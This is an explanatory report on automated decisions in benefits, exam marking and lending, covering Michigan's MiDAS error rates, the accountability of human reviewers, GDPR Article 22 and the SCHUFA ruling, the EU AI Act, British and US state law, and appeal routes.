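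Some of the harm did not begin with the model, because staff also opened fraud investigations into whole groups of parents for using the same childcare agency. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. People chose the risk factors, checked the files and enforced the debts, so the harm cannot be blamed on a lack of human involvement.

### Michigan's error rates with and without staff

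Michigan's unemployment agency is unusual in having error rates for fraud accusations made with and without staff involvement. In 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that both looked for fraud and automatically charged people with it, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. One woman who had been let go by a cleaning company received a letter demanding more than $13,000 in benefits and fines, although she had been eligible. MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and covered cases going back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

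Another claimant, Martin, had to report her pay from a part-time job each week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her income for the week. Northern Express reports that her employer had given the state her actual pay for each week, and that MiDAS concluded from the mismatch that she had committed fraud. No person reviewed the case first. Someone who added the two weeks together should have got the same total from both sets of figures. Martin took a year and a half to clear her name.

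The system flagged 53,633 cases, and a state review of some of them found it wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, a union newspaper article, gives the figures behind that percentage. The state then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified with some staff involvement. The table compares the first review with the interim results of the second, which come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

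| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

Press reports on the completed review in August 2017 gave somewhat lower error rates, 85% for the computer alone and 44% with staff involved. In both sets of figures, findings that involved staff were much more reliable, but nearly half of them were still wrong.

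The published rates don't show whether staff halved the error rate, did much more than that, or had no effect. Suppose they began with 100 suspected frauds of which only 7 were real, the same share as in the cases the computer decided alone. To get the error rate down to 47.5% without clearing any real frauds, they would have had to clear about 87 of the 93 innocent people. Those people would not appear in the table, which covers only findings of fraud. Alternatively, the agency may have sent staff the cases with stronger evidence. Just over half of those might have been real frauds from the start, in which case staff could have approved every accusation and the error rate would have been the same.

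The reasons for the reversals suggest that at least some of the review was poor. In 72% of the reversed cases with staff involvement, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged a year's pay. Staff who started from that average would have repeated the mistake.

In August 2015, the agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings and had trained staff make them instead. After its reviews, it began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency. The Ford School (2024), the University of Michigan's school of public policy, says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and describes a further $20 million settlement. The 93% figure covers only a sample of the cases that the computer decided alone, though it is often quoted for the whole system.

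### How much time a reviewer has

Even a capable, well-informed reviewer needs time. Green told the Financial Times that people who oversee algorithms often have tight schedules and many cases (Ford School, 2025). Michigan's agency was also short of capacity. A September 2014 report, quoted by Government Technology, found that older cases made up 33% of the agency's workload and predicted that the backlog would continue.

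Suppose one employee has to review 1,000 cases in a week and has 30 hours for it after meetings and breaks. She has 108 seconds per case to open the file, read it, compare it with the software's result and record her decision. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, she can do 180 a week, and the agency would need five or six reviewers to check every case.

A manager who can't hire more reviewers has to choose which cases to check properly. If the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, a random 180 will contain about nine of them. If the software gives a confidence rating, and half of its errors are among the 180 cases with the lowest ratings, she could find up to 25 by checking those cases instead. The other 25 would go through unchecked because their ratings were higher. An agency could use some of her time to check a random sample of highly rated decisions and estimate how common such errors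 are.

The agency could also give priority to reviewing decisions that would do the most harm if wrong. A demand for thousands of pounds deserves 10 minutes of a reviewer's time more than a £2 adjustment does. In Michigan, the obvious candidates for review were findings of fraud, which carried fines, but the agency had automated them.

### How to check the reviewer

The override rate, the share of results that reviewers change, is a poor measure of whether review is genuine, though organisations sometimes cite it as evidence. The reviewer who corrected 30 errors and introduced 38 changed 68 results in 1,000, a rate of 6.8%. A colleague who corrected the same 30 errors and introduced none would have a rate of 3% and look less diligent, even though she would leave 20 errors rather than 58.

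If a manager sets a target for overrides, staff can meet it by changing borderline results at random, so override rates are more useful as a warning. If a reviewer has changed nothing in 5,000 cases, or her override rate falls by half when her workload doubles, her manager should find out why. Comparing rates for different groups of claimants can also show whether she makes allowances for some people and not others, though the rates may also differ because the software made more mistakes about one group.

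Planting errors among a reviewer's cases gives more direct evidence. If she catches 12 of 20, her observed catch rate is 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%.

The agency also has to plant files in which the result is correct. Otherwise, it could not detect a reviewer who rejects everything, since she would catch every planted error. The two kinds of test give estimates of *c* and *f*, and a separate audit of the software gives *e*, so the agency can work out whether she reduces errors overall.

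Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, since whoever writes them can include only mistakes they have thought of. A Michigan manager who believed in averaging wages would not have planted an averaged wage as an error. Staff may also recognise test files, or pay more attention in weeks when they expect them. Testing whether a reviewer notices mistakes also doesn't show whether her employer lets her correct them, so the agency would have to follow some of her real corrections to see whether they took effect.

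To find errors that nobody thought to plant, an agency can give a random sample of real cases to experienced officers who haven't seen the software's result. They decide each case from scratch and can contact the claimant or employer. This is slow and expensive, and the officers will make some mistakes. But it is the only one of these checks likely to have exposed the wage averaging, because the officers would have asked for the real pay records.

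### Acceptance without fewer errors

Supporters of human oversight usually expect it to build trust by making decisions safer. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates this reasoning, which is behind the EU's AI Act, with an imaginary hospital system. Staff detect and correct the system's flawed outputs, which should help patients and the public trust it. A reviewer with 1.8 minutes per case may reassure people just as much without correcting many errors.

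Aoki's result suggests that an assurance alone can raise trust. The loan and permit experiments suggest that the gain may be small or absent, so adding a reviewer only to win people over might not work. Participants in these experiments were not told how many errors the reviewer caught, so the results cannot show whether people would respond differently to a good reviewer than to a useless one.

People seem to care when they learn that human review isn't meaningful. In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, trust was lower among people who read that supervisors approved most decisions without meaningful review. The same warning also said that AI handled appeals, so the poor review may explain only part of the drop.

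Researchers could test this by giving every participant the same description of software that decides on a benefit, then randomly adding one of three statements: an official reviews each decision; an official reviews each decision in under two minutes and catches 1 error in 10; or an official reviews each decision in 10 minutes and catches 6 errors in 10. If acceptance were as high with the first statement as with the third, people would be assuming that review is thorough unless told otherwise.

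An agency would then have little financial reason to correct them. In the workload example, proper checks need five or six employees, while a nominal reviewer costs one salary and lets the agency say truthfully that a person looks at every case. Claimants can't tell from a decision letter which arrangement the agency uses.

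## Who answers for an automated decision, and when the law requires a person

A clerk who approves every result without reading it corrects no errors, but she gives her employer someone to blame when a decision is wrong. This is a poor substitute for accountability, which requires an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, justify it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens adds that this person or body must answer to someone, such as a court or a parliament, who can ask questions and pass judgement.

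Being accountable for a decision means having to explain it and correct it if it is wrong. This is different from causing the decision, being to blame for it or being liable for it in court. Suppose a contractor's programmer, updating an agency's benefits software, types the savings limit as £1,000 instead of £10,000, and a manager at the agency skips the usual tests to meet a deadline. The software then refuses a woman with £4,000 in savings. The programmer's slip caused the refusal, but the manager deserves much of the blame, because the tests are there to catch such slips. A court might hold the agency liable and order it to compensate the woman, but let it recover the money from the contractor. None of this explains the refusal to her. The agency is accountable if it has to tell her why she was refused, withdraw the refusal and put things right, whoever made the mistake.

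An agency can also be accountable without being to blame, for example when it relied in good faith on a false figure from an employer. A company can be liable with very little accountability if it settles a lawsuit and never explains what happened.

### Whether a person must have decided

One argument against full automation goes as follows:

1. A decision with serious consequences needs someone who can answer for it.
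2. Only a person who considered the case can answer for it.
3. When a decision is fully automated, nobody considered the case.

If all three premises are true, nobody can answer for a fully automated decision, and organisations should not make serious decisions that way. The third is true by definition, so the argument depends on the other two.

Compensating people for mistakes doesn't remove the need to explain decisions. Many claimants who were wrongly refused would prefer £500 to a letter of explanation, but somebody still has to establish that a refusal was wrong, which is hard without knowing the reasons for it. An agency that pays compensation without finding out what happened will also probably repeat the mistake.

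The second premise is much weaker, because organisations routinely answer for things that no single employee decided. A minister answers to Parliament for the work of officials she has never met. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation, and that officer need not consider individual cases. When software applies a fixed rule, the agency can also explain the result completely, just as it could if an official had done the sum by hand. For example, it can show a claimant who earned £500 why she received £250.

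The organisation's answer is less satisfactory for a learned model. A lender can tell Priya, the freelancer with the new contract, that its model predicts defaults well on average. That may justify using the model, but it doesn't explain why the lender refused *her*. The problem is different for decisions that call for judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. The justification for such a decision is normally that somebody weighed her reasons. If nobody did, the agency can only look for a justification afterwards. An officer could consider the case afresh and might reach the same result, but the claimant would already have lost money because of a decision that nobody could yet defend.

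Organisations also bear consequences differently from people. When a court orders a public agency to pay, the money comes from taxpayers, and the managers responsible may have moved to other jobs. British financial regulation addresses part of this problem by making firms assign areas of responsibility to named senior managers. Regulators can penalise these managers if they failed to take reasonable steps. A senior manager can therefore be accountable for a credit-scoring system without deciding any loan applications.

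So the second premise should probably require only that someone with authority over the system answer for it and be able to find out why a particular person got a particular result. A fully automated benefits calculator can meet that requirement, but an opaque model may not. People can fail to meet it too. The Dutch staff who checked childcare benefit claims could not have told parents why the model had flagged them, and examiners can't fully explain how they arrive at a mark.

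### The worker who takes the blame

Putting a person in the process can even make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people may wrongly hold someone responsible who had little control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry. This can happen by accident or by design.

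Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and how journalists covered them. Memex's *This morning’s Observer column*, a post by the journalist John Naughton, lists the people she had in mind: the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane, and the safety driver in one of Uber's self-driving cars. In an earlier talk, described in University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, she criticised the assurance that a "human in the loop" will always be able to overrule the machine.

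The benefits reviewer with 108 seconds per case is in a similar position. If she approves a wrongful refusal, her name is on the file, though her manager set her workload and somebody else bought the software. She would deserve more blame if she had 10 minutes, saw a payslip that contradicted the software and approved the refusal anyway. Her blame depends on what she could reasonably have noticed and changed. Review is also meaningful only if she can notice and change errors, so an employer that doesn't make this possible has little right to blame her.

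After a plane crash, the pilot is an obvious person to blame, but most claimants never learn the name of the clerk who handled their file. The public may therefore be more likely to blame the software than the clerk. Boris Johnson blamed the software in 2020 when he called the A-level grading model a "mutant algorithm", although people had chosen the model, known what it was for and approved its use. Blaming software can protect managers just as well as blaming a clerk.

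### Who should answer for a wrong decision

For benefits, exam marks and loans, the organisation with the power to change the result should answer to the person affected, because it chose to use the software and that person usually has no dealings with the supplier. Inside the organisation, responsibility depends on what went wrong. The table gives some invented examples.

| | Wrong benefit refusal | Wrong exam mark | Wrong loan refusal |
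|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers to the person affected | The agency | The exam board | The lender, and the credit reference agency for its score |
| Supplier at fault | Its code doubles part-time earnings | Its model reads only the first half of an essay | Its score includes a stranger's debts |
| Manager at fault | She approved a rule that averages earnings | He skipped tests on a new question | She set a cut-off without checking how many good borrowers it excludes |
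| Front-line worker at fault | He ignored a payslip in the file | The examiner confirmed a mark without reading the essay | The loan officer ignored a contract the applicant had sent |

More than one of these people can be at fault. An agency that accepts faulty code without testing it can't put all the blame on its supplier. But if a teacher pastes coursework into a general-purpose chatbot and copies out the mark, the company behind the chatbot may have a good defence, that it never offered the product for marking. The teacher and the school would then bear more of the responsibility.

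Responsibility is hardest to assign for loans, because a lender that buys a credit score and the agency that calculated it can each blame the other. The EU's highest court addressed this problem in 2023, in a case about the main legal limit on automated decisions in Europe.

### Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a prohibition that organisations must obey even if nobody complains.

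Article 22 of the GDPR covers fixed rules as well as learned models, so it would cover a formula like Robodebt's. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article can also cover exam marks, since the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written answers are personal data.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may make a fully automated decision if:

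- it is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights
- the person has explicitly consented

A benefits agency or public exam board that automates decisions would normally need the second exception. A lender might rely on the first or third, though consent means little if the applicant can't get a loan without giving it. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

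When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The court requires the same minimum from national laws that authorise automated decisions. The exceptions therefore allow software to decide without a person's involvement, provided that someone can step in afterwards.

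An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee, because the article applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Guidelines from European data protection regulators rule out token involvement. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. This is the right test, but it is difficult to enforce, because a regulator can't tell from an employee's approvals alone whether she considered the data.

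### When a score is the decision

The 2023 case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It also said its business partners made the actual decisions.

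OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether a score could count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court of Justice examined the three conditions of Article 22. First, there must be a decision. The regulation doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. This was not in dispute, since SCHUFA's software produced the score. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused loans to consumers whose scores were too low. The Court of Justice concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision.

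The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender had made a decision, OQ could have demanded information about the score's logic only from the lender, which generally didn't have it, and not from SCHUFA, which did. Treating the score as a decision gives her the right to demand it from SCHUFA. As the lawyer Ruth Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duties in Article 22 therefore fall on the credit reference agency, not just on the lender. In 2025 the court considered how much such a company must disclose, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet, another credit information company.

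The court's reasoning covers the earlier example of a lender that refuses everyone whose score, bought from another company, is below 600. Neither company can avoid responsibility by saying that the other made the decision. The reasoning would still apply if a bank employee signed each refusal, provided that a low score nearly always led to refusal.

However, the result depends on how lenders use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about banks' behaviour. If two banks buy the same score, one might refuse 98 of every 100 applicants below 600, while the other also considers income and past dealings and refuses 60. The score would probably count as a decision at the first bank but not at the second, although the credit reference agency calculates it the same way for both and may not know how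 either uses it. To avoid the ruling, lenders could take more account of other evidence, which would help Priya, or they could merely say that they do.

SCHUFA can still produce credit scores after the ruling, but it needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought German law might authorise scoring but had serious doubts, because the relevant provision regulated only the use of a score, not its calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges.

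The same reasoning could apply to risk scores for benefits. If officials refused almost everyone a model flagged, the flag would look like the real decision. In Amsterdam, a flag would have led only to an investigation, though an unannounced home visit might itself count as a significant effect.

### Plans to change Article 22

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposed amendments to several EU laws on data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Although the exceptions are already wide, under a prohibition an organisation that automates a decision has to show that one of them applies. This is an important protection for people who don't know that software decided their case.

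National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were also reluctant. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that seemed to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an official note from April, said that a later draft preserved both the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of the article.

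The Council's drafts did keep one change that would make automated lending easier to justify. At present, it is unclear when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, automation is hardly ever necessary for a loan, because a loan officer can decide almost any application. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would let a lender rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. If several automated methods worked equally well, the lender would have to use the least intrusive one. Borrowers would still have their right to human intervention afterwards. Benefits would be largely unaffected, because a claim for benefits is not a contract.

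The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and the wording may have changed since June. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. It reports disagreements about cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, so the votes are not evidence of a dispute over automated decisions. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. EU leaders had wanted a deal by the end of 2026. The existing article applies until there is a deal.

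### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, which means that suppliers and users have extra duties, not that the uses are banned. All three kinds of decision are on the list:

- **Benefits:** systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.
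- **Exams:** systems that evaluate learning outcomes, which would include marking.
- **Loans:** systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except those that detect financial fraud.

The EU AI Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The Act would probably not cover a formula like Robodebt's, although Article 22 of the GDPR would. Some of the largest known failures in benefits involved simple arithmetic, so a legislator worried about the number of people harmed might well have wanted the Act to cover such formulas.

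Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be made aware of automation bias. Under a separate article, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Banks that lack a "kill switch" for their models would need to make changes to comply if they operated in the EU.

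Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out what suppliers have to build, but it doesn't give a refused borrower the right to have a person review her application. An overseer could watch the statistics for 10,000 automated refusals, spot nothing unusual and never read one of them. Whether that is enough depends on the system's risks, because the Act requires oversight to be proportionate to them. The Act allows a human to be "on the loop", supervising the system, while Article 22 of the GDPR starts from the idea that a human should be "in the loop", taking part in each decision.

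These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May the Parliament and the Council agreed a new timetable for high-risk systems, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review, a legal news site, reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect in July. The duties for the listed uses, including benefits, exams and loans, now start on 2 December 2027. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit before then, that person can still rely on Article 22, but not on Article 14's oversight standards.

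### Britain after the Data (Use and Access) Act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser provisions, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now use software alone to make most significant decisions, provided they offer safeguards, and no longer have to meet one of the three exceptions. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

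The safeguards are similar to those in the EU. An organisation must tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The practical difference for someone wrongly refused may therefore be small. The main difference arises when an organisation is deciding whether to automate, because a lender in France needs a legal reason to do without a person, while one in England mostly needs a complaints procedure.

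British law more clearly defines a fully automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so approval by a clerk who confirms results unread should not count. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful. Since a government department runs the benefits system, the government could in effect help write the test for its own decisions. British courts may also take the SCHUFA ruling, which came after Brexit, into account, but they don't have to follow it.

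England has a stricter rule for exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, bans the use of AI as the sole marker, so a person must be involved before a student receives a mark, even if the student consents to AI marking alone. The ban is not part of data protection law, so Ofqual could change it without an amendment to the 2025 Act.

### American states

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and the states differ widely. The version of New York's LOADinG Act that the governor signed in December 2024 would have barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance without continuing and meaningful human review. The legislature's amendments in early 2025 concentrated on a public inventory of state AI systems and on protecting public employees. The signed version shows what the sponsors wanted, but it is not a reliable basis for saying that New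 Yorkers on benefits are guaranteed a human decision.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering areas including lending, education and essential government services. As passed, it required an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a consequential decision to tell the person beforehand. If the decision went against them, they could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Businesses complained about the cost. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, while debate continued over whether to replace it. The 2024 text is therefore a more reliable guide to what legislators first intended than to what lenders must now do.

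California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making on matters such as loans or educational credentials. A business must explain this use to consumers beforehand and usually let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

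California has an unusually specific test for human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules cover businesses but not state benefit agencies, and California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers. Many bank loans may therefore fall outside the rules, even though lending is among the decisions they list.

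### What the public asks for

These laws match public opinion most closely on disclosure. About three quarters of Americans in the Rutgers survey wanted disclosure from companies and schools, and 76% wanted it from employers who evaluate workers or job applicants, so demand hardly depends on who is deciding. Rutgers University also reports that 59% favoured strict regulation of AI because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation.

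The table compares the rules with two other things people say they want: a person who makes the final decision and a right to reach a person afterwards.

| Law | Must people be told? | Must a person decide first? | Can people get a human afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 and related duties | Yes, if the decision is fully automated | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, when an exception applies |
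| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, even if AI only assists | No, but someone must oversee the system | No general right |
| UK, 2025 Act | Yes, if the decision is fully automated | Mostly only if it uses sensitive data | Yes |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Yes | No | Yes, on appeal, if technically feasible |
| California, from January 2027 | Yes | Only if the person can opt out and does so | Yes, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out |

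Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell people that it makes fully automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Those provisions impose no such duty if an employee makes the decision with advice from software. The AI Act will partly fill this gap by requiring organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation, notes that the May agreement set fixed dates for this duty too.

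A sentence deep in a privacy policy could meet the requirements of some of these laws without satisfying many of the people surveyed. The Rutgers question, as reported, didn't specify when organisations should tell people or how much they should say. A useful notice would come with the decision and name the organisation that can change it, including any credit reference agency whose score was decisive. Organisations have a reason to be less open, since people may trust a result less once they know AI produced it. But a claimant who doesn't know her refusal was automated has no reason to ask for the human intervention she is entitled to.

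The laws are further from public opinion on who should decide. Very few Americans would leave the final decision on loans and similar matters to AI alone, yet most of these laws allow it under some conditions. Only Ofqual's rule for exams comes close to what other Americans say they want. European law on benefits and loans is closer to the views in the Johns Hopkins poll, in which most people wanted a legal right to human help.

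Article 22 applies equally to automatic approvals and refusals that have significant effects. If it required human involvement only before refusals, as suggested earlier for benefits, a higher interest rate would have to count as a partial refusal. Otherwise, lenders could avoid the rule by approving everyone on worse terms.

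## Reasons, review and appeal

European and British law often lets software decide alone, provided the person affected can reach a human afterwards. This protects people only if they find out about a wrong decision, understand what went wrong and can get somebody to change it.

### From notice to appeal

Suppose Maria, who has £4,000 in savings, applies for the invented benefit that pays nothing to anyone with more than £10,000. The agency's records also credit her with an £8,000 account that belongs to another woman with the same name, so the software counts £12,000 and refuses her claim.

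Maria needs *notice*, a message stating what the agency decided, that software made the decision and how she can challenge it. Without it, she may think her claim is still in a queue. She also needs *reasons*, the facts and rules that produced the result. If the notice states only that she "does not meet the conditions", she might send in payslips when the problem is her savings. She will see the mistake at once if the notice lists both savings accounts.

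She can then ask for *correction* of the data. Removing the account from her record doesn't undo the refusal, so she also needs a *review*, in which the same agency decides her claim again. A review without the correction would achieve nothing, because an official who saw £12,000 would refuse her too. If the agency insists that the second account is hers, she can *appeal* to an independent body, such as a tribunal, which can look at the bank's records and overrule the agency. People often call a review an appeal too, but a review is less independent, because the agency has a reason to defend its own decision.

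The link between review and appeal is weaker than the others, because a tribunal could hear Maria's case without an internal review. But a review can correct a mistaken identity within days, which leaves the tribunal more time for real disputes.

Maria is contesting the data used in her case, but Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, asks on what grounds people can contest a decision if the algorithm did exactly what its programmers intended. It also asks whether people should be able to contest the use of an algorithm at all. The first question applies to the claimant with £10,040 in savings, because a reviewer who has to follow the rule can only confirm the refusal. She would have to persuade a court that the rule is unlawful, or politicians that it is too harsh.

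### What people want from a review

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 72% of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, 65% said an option to appeal would, and 61% said information on how a system had made a decision about them would. Respondents could choose several answers, so the 65% figure doesn't show that people would accept an appeal in place of a human check beforehand.

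The chance to appeal mattered to participants in two of the experiments described earlier, the British permit experiment and the one about Kim's refused loan, but it made no detectable difference in Dong and colleagues' study of benefit claims.

One possible explanation is that participants in the permit experiment compared systems with and without an appeal side by side, as Binns and colleagues' participants compared styles of explanation. That doesn't account for the loan experiment, where each participant saw only one version. People may care more about an appeal once they can picture needing one. In the loan experiment, the bank had already refused Kim, whereas Dong's participants were choosing who should decide a claim.

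In an experiment published in 2022, Henrietta Lyons of the University of Melbourne and three colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. The options differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review and a quick result. In a survey, they also rated human review with a chance to take part as the fairest process. Their reasons included dignity, being properly understood and a better chance of a favourable outcome.

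Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) examined the last of these reasons in a follow-up, *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. They proposed that people want a human reviewer because a human seems easier to influence. In their online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. They valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the result and make sure the reviewer understood them.

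This is a mixed argument for human review. Maria would influence the reviewer by showing her a bank statement, which makes the decision more accurate, but another claimant might use charm or persistence, which makes the decision depend on who is good at arguing. The preference also doesn't show that human reviewers find more errors. For a mistake like Maria's, rerunning the software with the right figure would be as accurate as asking an official and much faster, as long as she could still go to a person if that didn't work.

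*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found that they mostly suggested existing ways to contest decisions, such as complaints procedures, ombudsmen and administrative review. Few considered whether these routes, which exist to catch human errors and biases, would work for algorithms. An official used to looking for a colleague's mistakes may confirm that the arithmetic is right but miss that the formula is wrong. The paper also points out that review by software would probably face the same objections about dignity and individual treatment as the original decision.

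### A British benefit decision

Someone who disagrees with a Universal Credit decision normally has a month to ask DWP for a "mandatory reconsideration", in which an official looks at the decision again. She can also ask for written reasons if the decision letter didn't include them. DWP has no fixed deadline for its answer. If DWP doesn't change the decision, she has another month to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is free and independent of the department.

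The tribunal considers the case afresh, as things stood on the date of the decision, and can replace the department's decision with its own. A further appeal to the Upper Tribunal is possible only on a point of law. In recent years claimants have won about six in ten tribunal hearings. Those hearings cover only people who persisted through the earlier stages, so the success rate doesn't measure the share of all decisions that were wrong.

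If software made the first decision, the notice should say so, because the claimant would otherwise assume that an official had already weighed what she wrote. The official who handles the reconsideration is the first person to consider the case. This may help the claimant, since he has no colleague's judgement to defer to. But he will get the same answer if he only enters the same data into the same software, so he has to check the facts with the claimant for the reconsideration to be worthwhile.

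Whether a person made the first decision matters less at the tribunal, because the judges decide for themselves if the claimant meets the legal conditions. The department can defend a fixed-rule calculation by showing the arithmetic. A learned risk score would help it very little, because no statute reduces people's entitlement for having a high score. The department would have to prove the facts that the score only suggested.

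However, claimants can't appeal to the tribunal against every decision. If DWP refuses to pay a Universal Credit advance, they can ask it to reconsider, but they have no right of appeal. DWP's risk-scoring model flags requests for these advances for staff to decide, so the people it flags have weaker rights to challenge a decision than people whose monthly award comes from a formula.

### A GCSE or A-level mark

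A student who doubts a mark usually goes through the school, which can ask the exam board for a copy of the script and then for a review of marking. The student has to agree, because a mark can go down as well as up. The board charges a fee, which it refunds if the grade changes. A different examiner then reviews the script.

The reviewer looks for marking errors rather than re-marking the script. Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* helps boards decide what counts as an error. Broadly, a mark is an error if no examiner could reasonably have given it. If the first examiner gave an essay 17 and the reviewer would have given it 19, the 17 stands as long as it was reasonable. A school that is still unhappy can appeal to the board on the grounds that there was a marking error or that procedure wasn't followed. Ofqual can then examine whether the board followed its procedures, but it doesn't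 re-mark the work.

This limit on reviewers makes sense when two experts disagree, because the second opinion is not obviously better than the first. If software gave the 17, there is no expert judgement for the reviewer to respect, so the student should get a fresh mark from an examiner. Ofqual's existing rules would at least prevent a second program from doing the review, because the definition of an assessor quoted by Gateway Qualifications covers reviewing marks as well as giving them.

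Sir Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, raised these problems with MPs in January 2026, according to the transcript of the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026). He said students should be able to ask why they got a mark, which is difficult when it comes from "an impenetrable black box". He said they should also be able to have "a different human being" look at their work. He then imagined a reviewer finding that AI had wrongly withheld a mark, and asked of the other candidates whom the same system had marked, "Are they all wrong, even if they have not asked for a review?"

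A human examiner who misreads a mark scheme also gives wrong marks to students who never complain. Ofqual already expects a board that discovers a failure through an appeal to look for other students affected by it. This could be easier with software, because a board can rerun a faulty program on every script, as Massachusetts did with its essays. It is harder if nobody can work out why the software went wrong, because the board would not know which other answers to check and might have to ask examiners to re-mark a large sample.

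The present system, in which people do the marking, has only moderate public support. Ofqual's *Perceptions of GCSEs, A levels, and Applied General qualifications in England* (2026) reports a YouGov survey from November and December 2025. For GCSEs, 51% of respondents agreed that reviews and appeals were fair and 16% disagreed. For A levels, 49% agreed and 14% disagreed. YouGov asked only people who already knew that the process existed. The table gives the results for five of the groups surveyed.

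| | Know the process exists | Have enough information about it | Think it fair for GCSEs | Think it unfair for GCSEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 67% | 34% | 49% | 6% |
| Parents | 73% | 37% | 46% | 9% |
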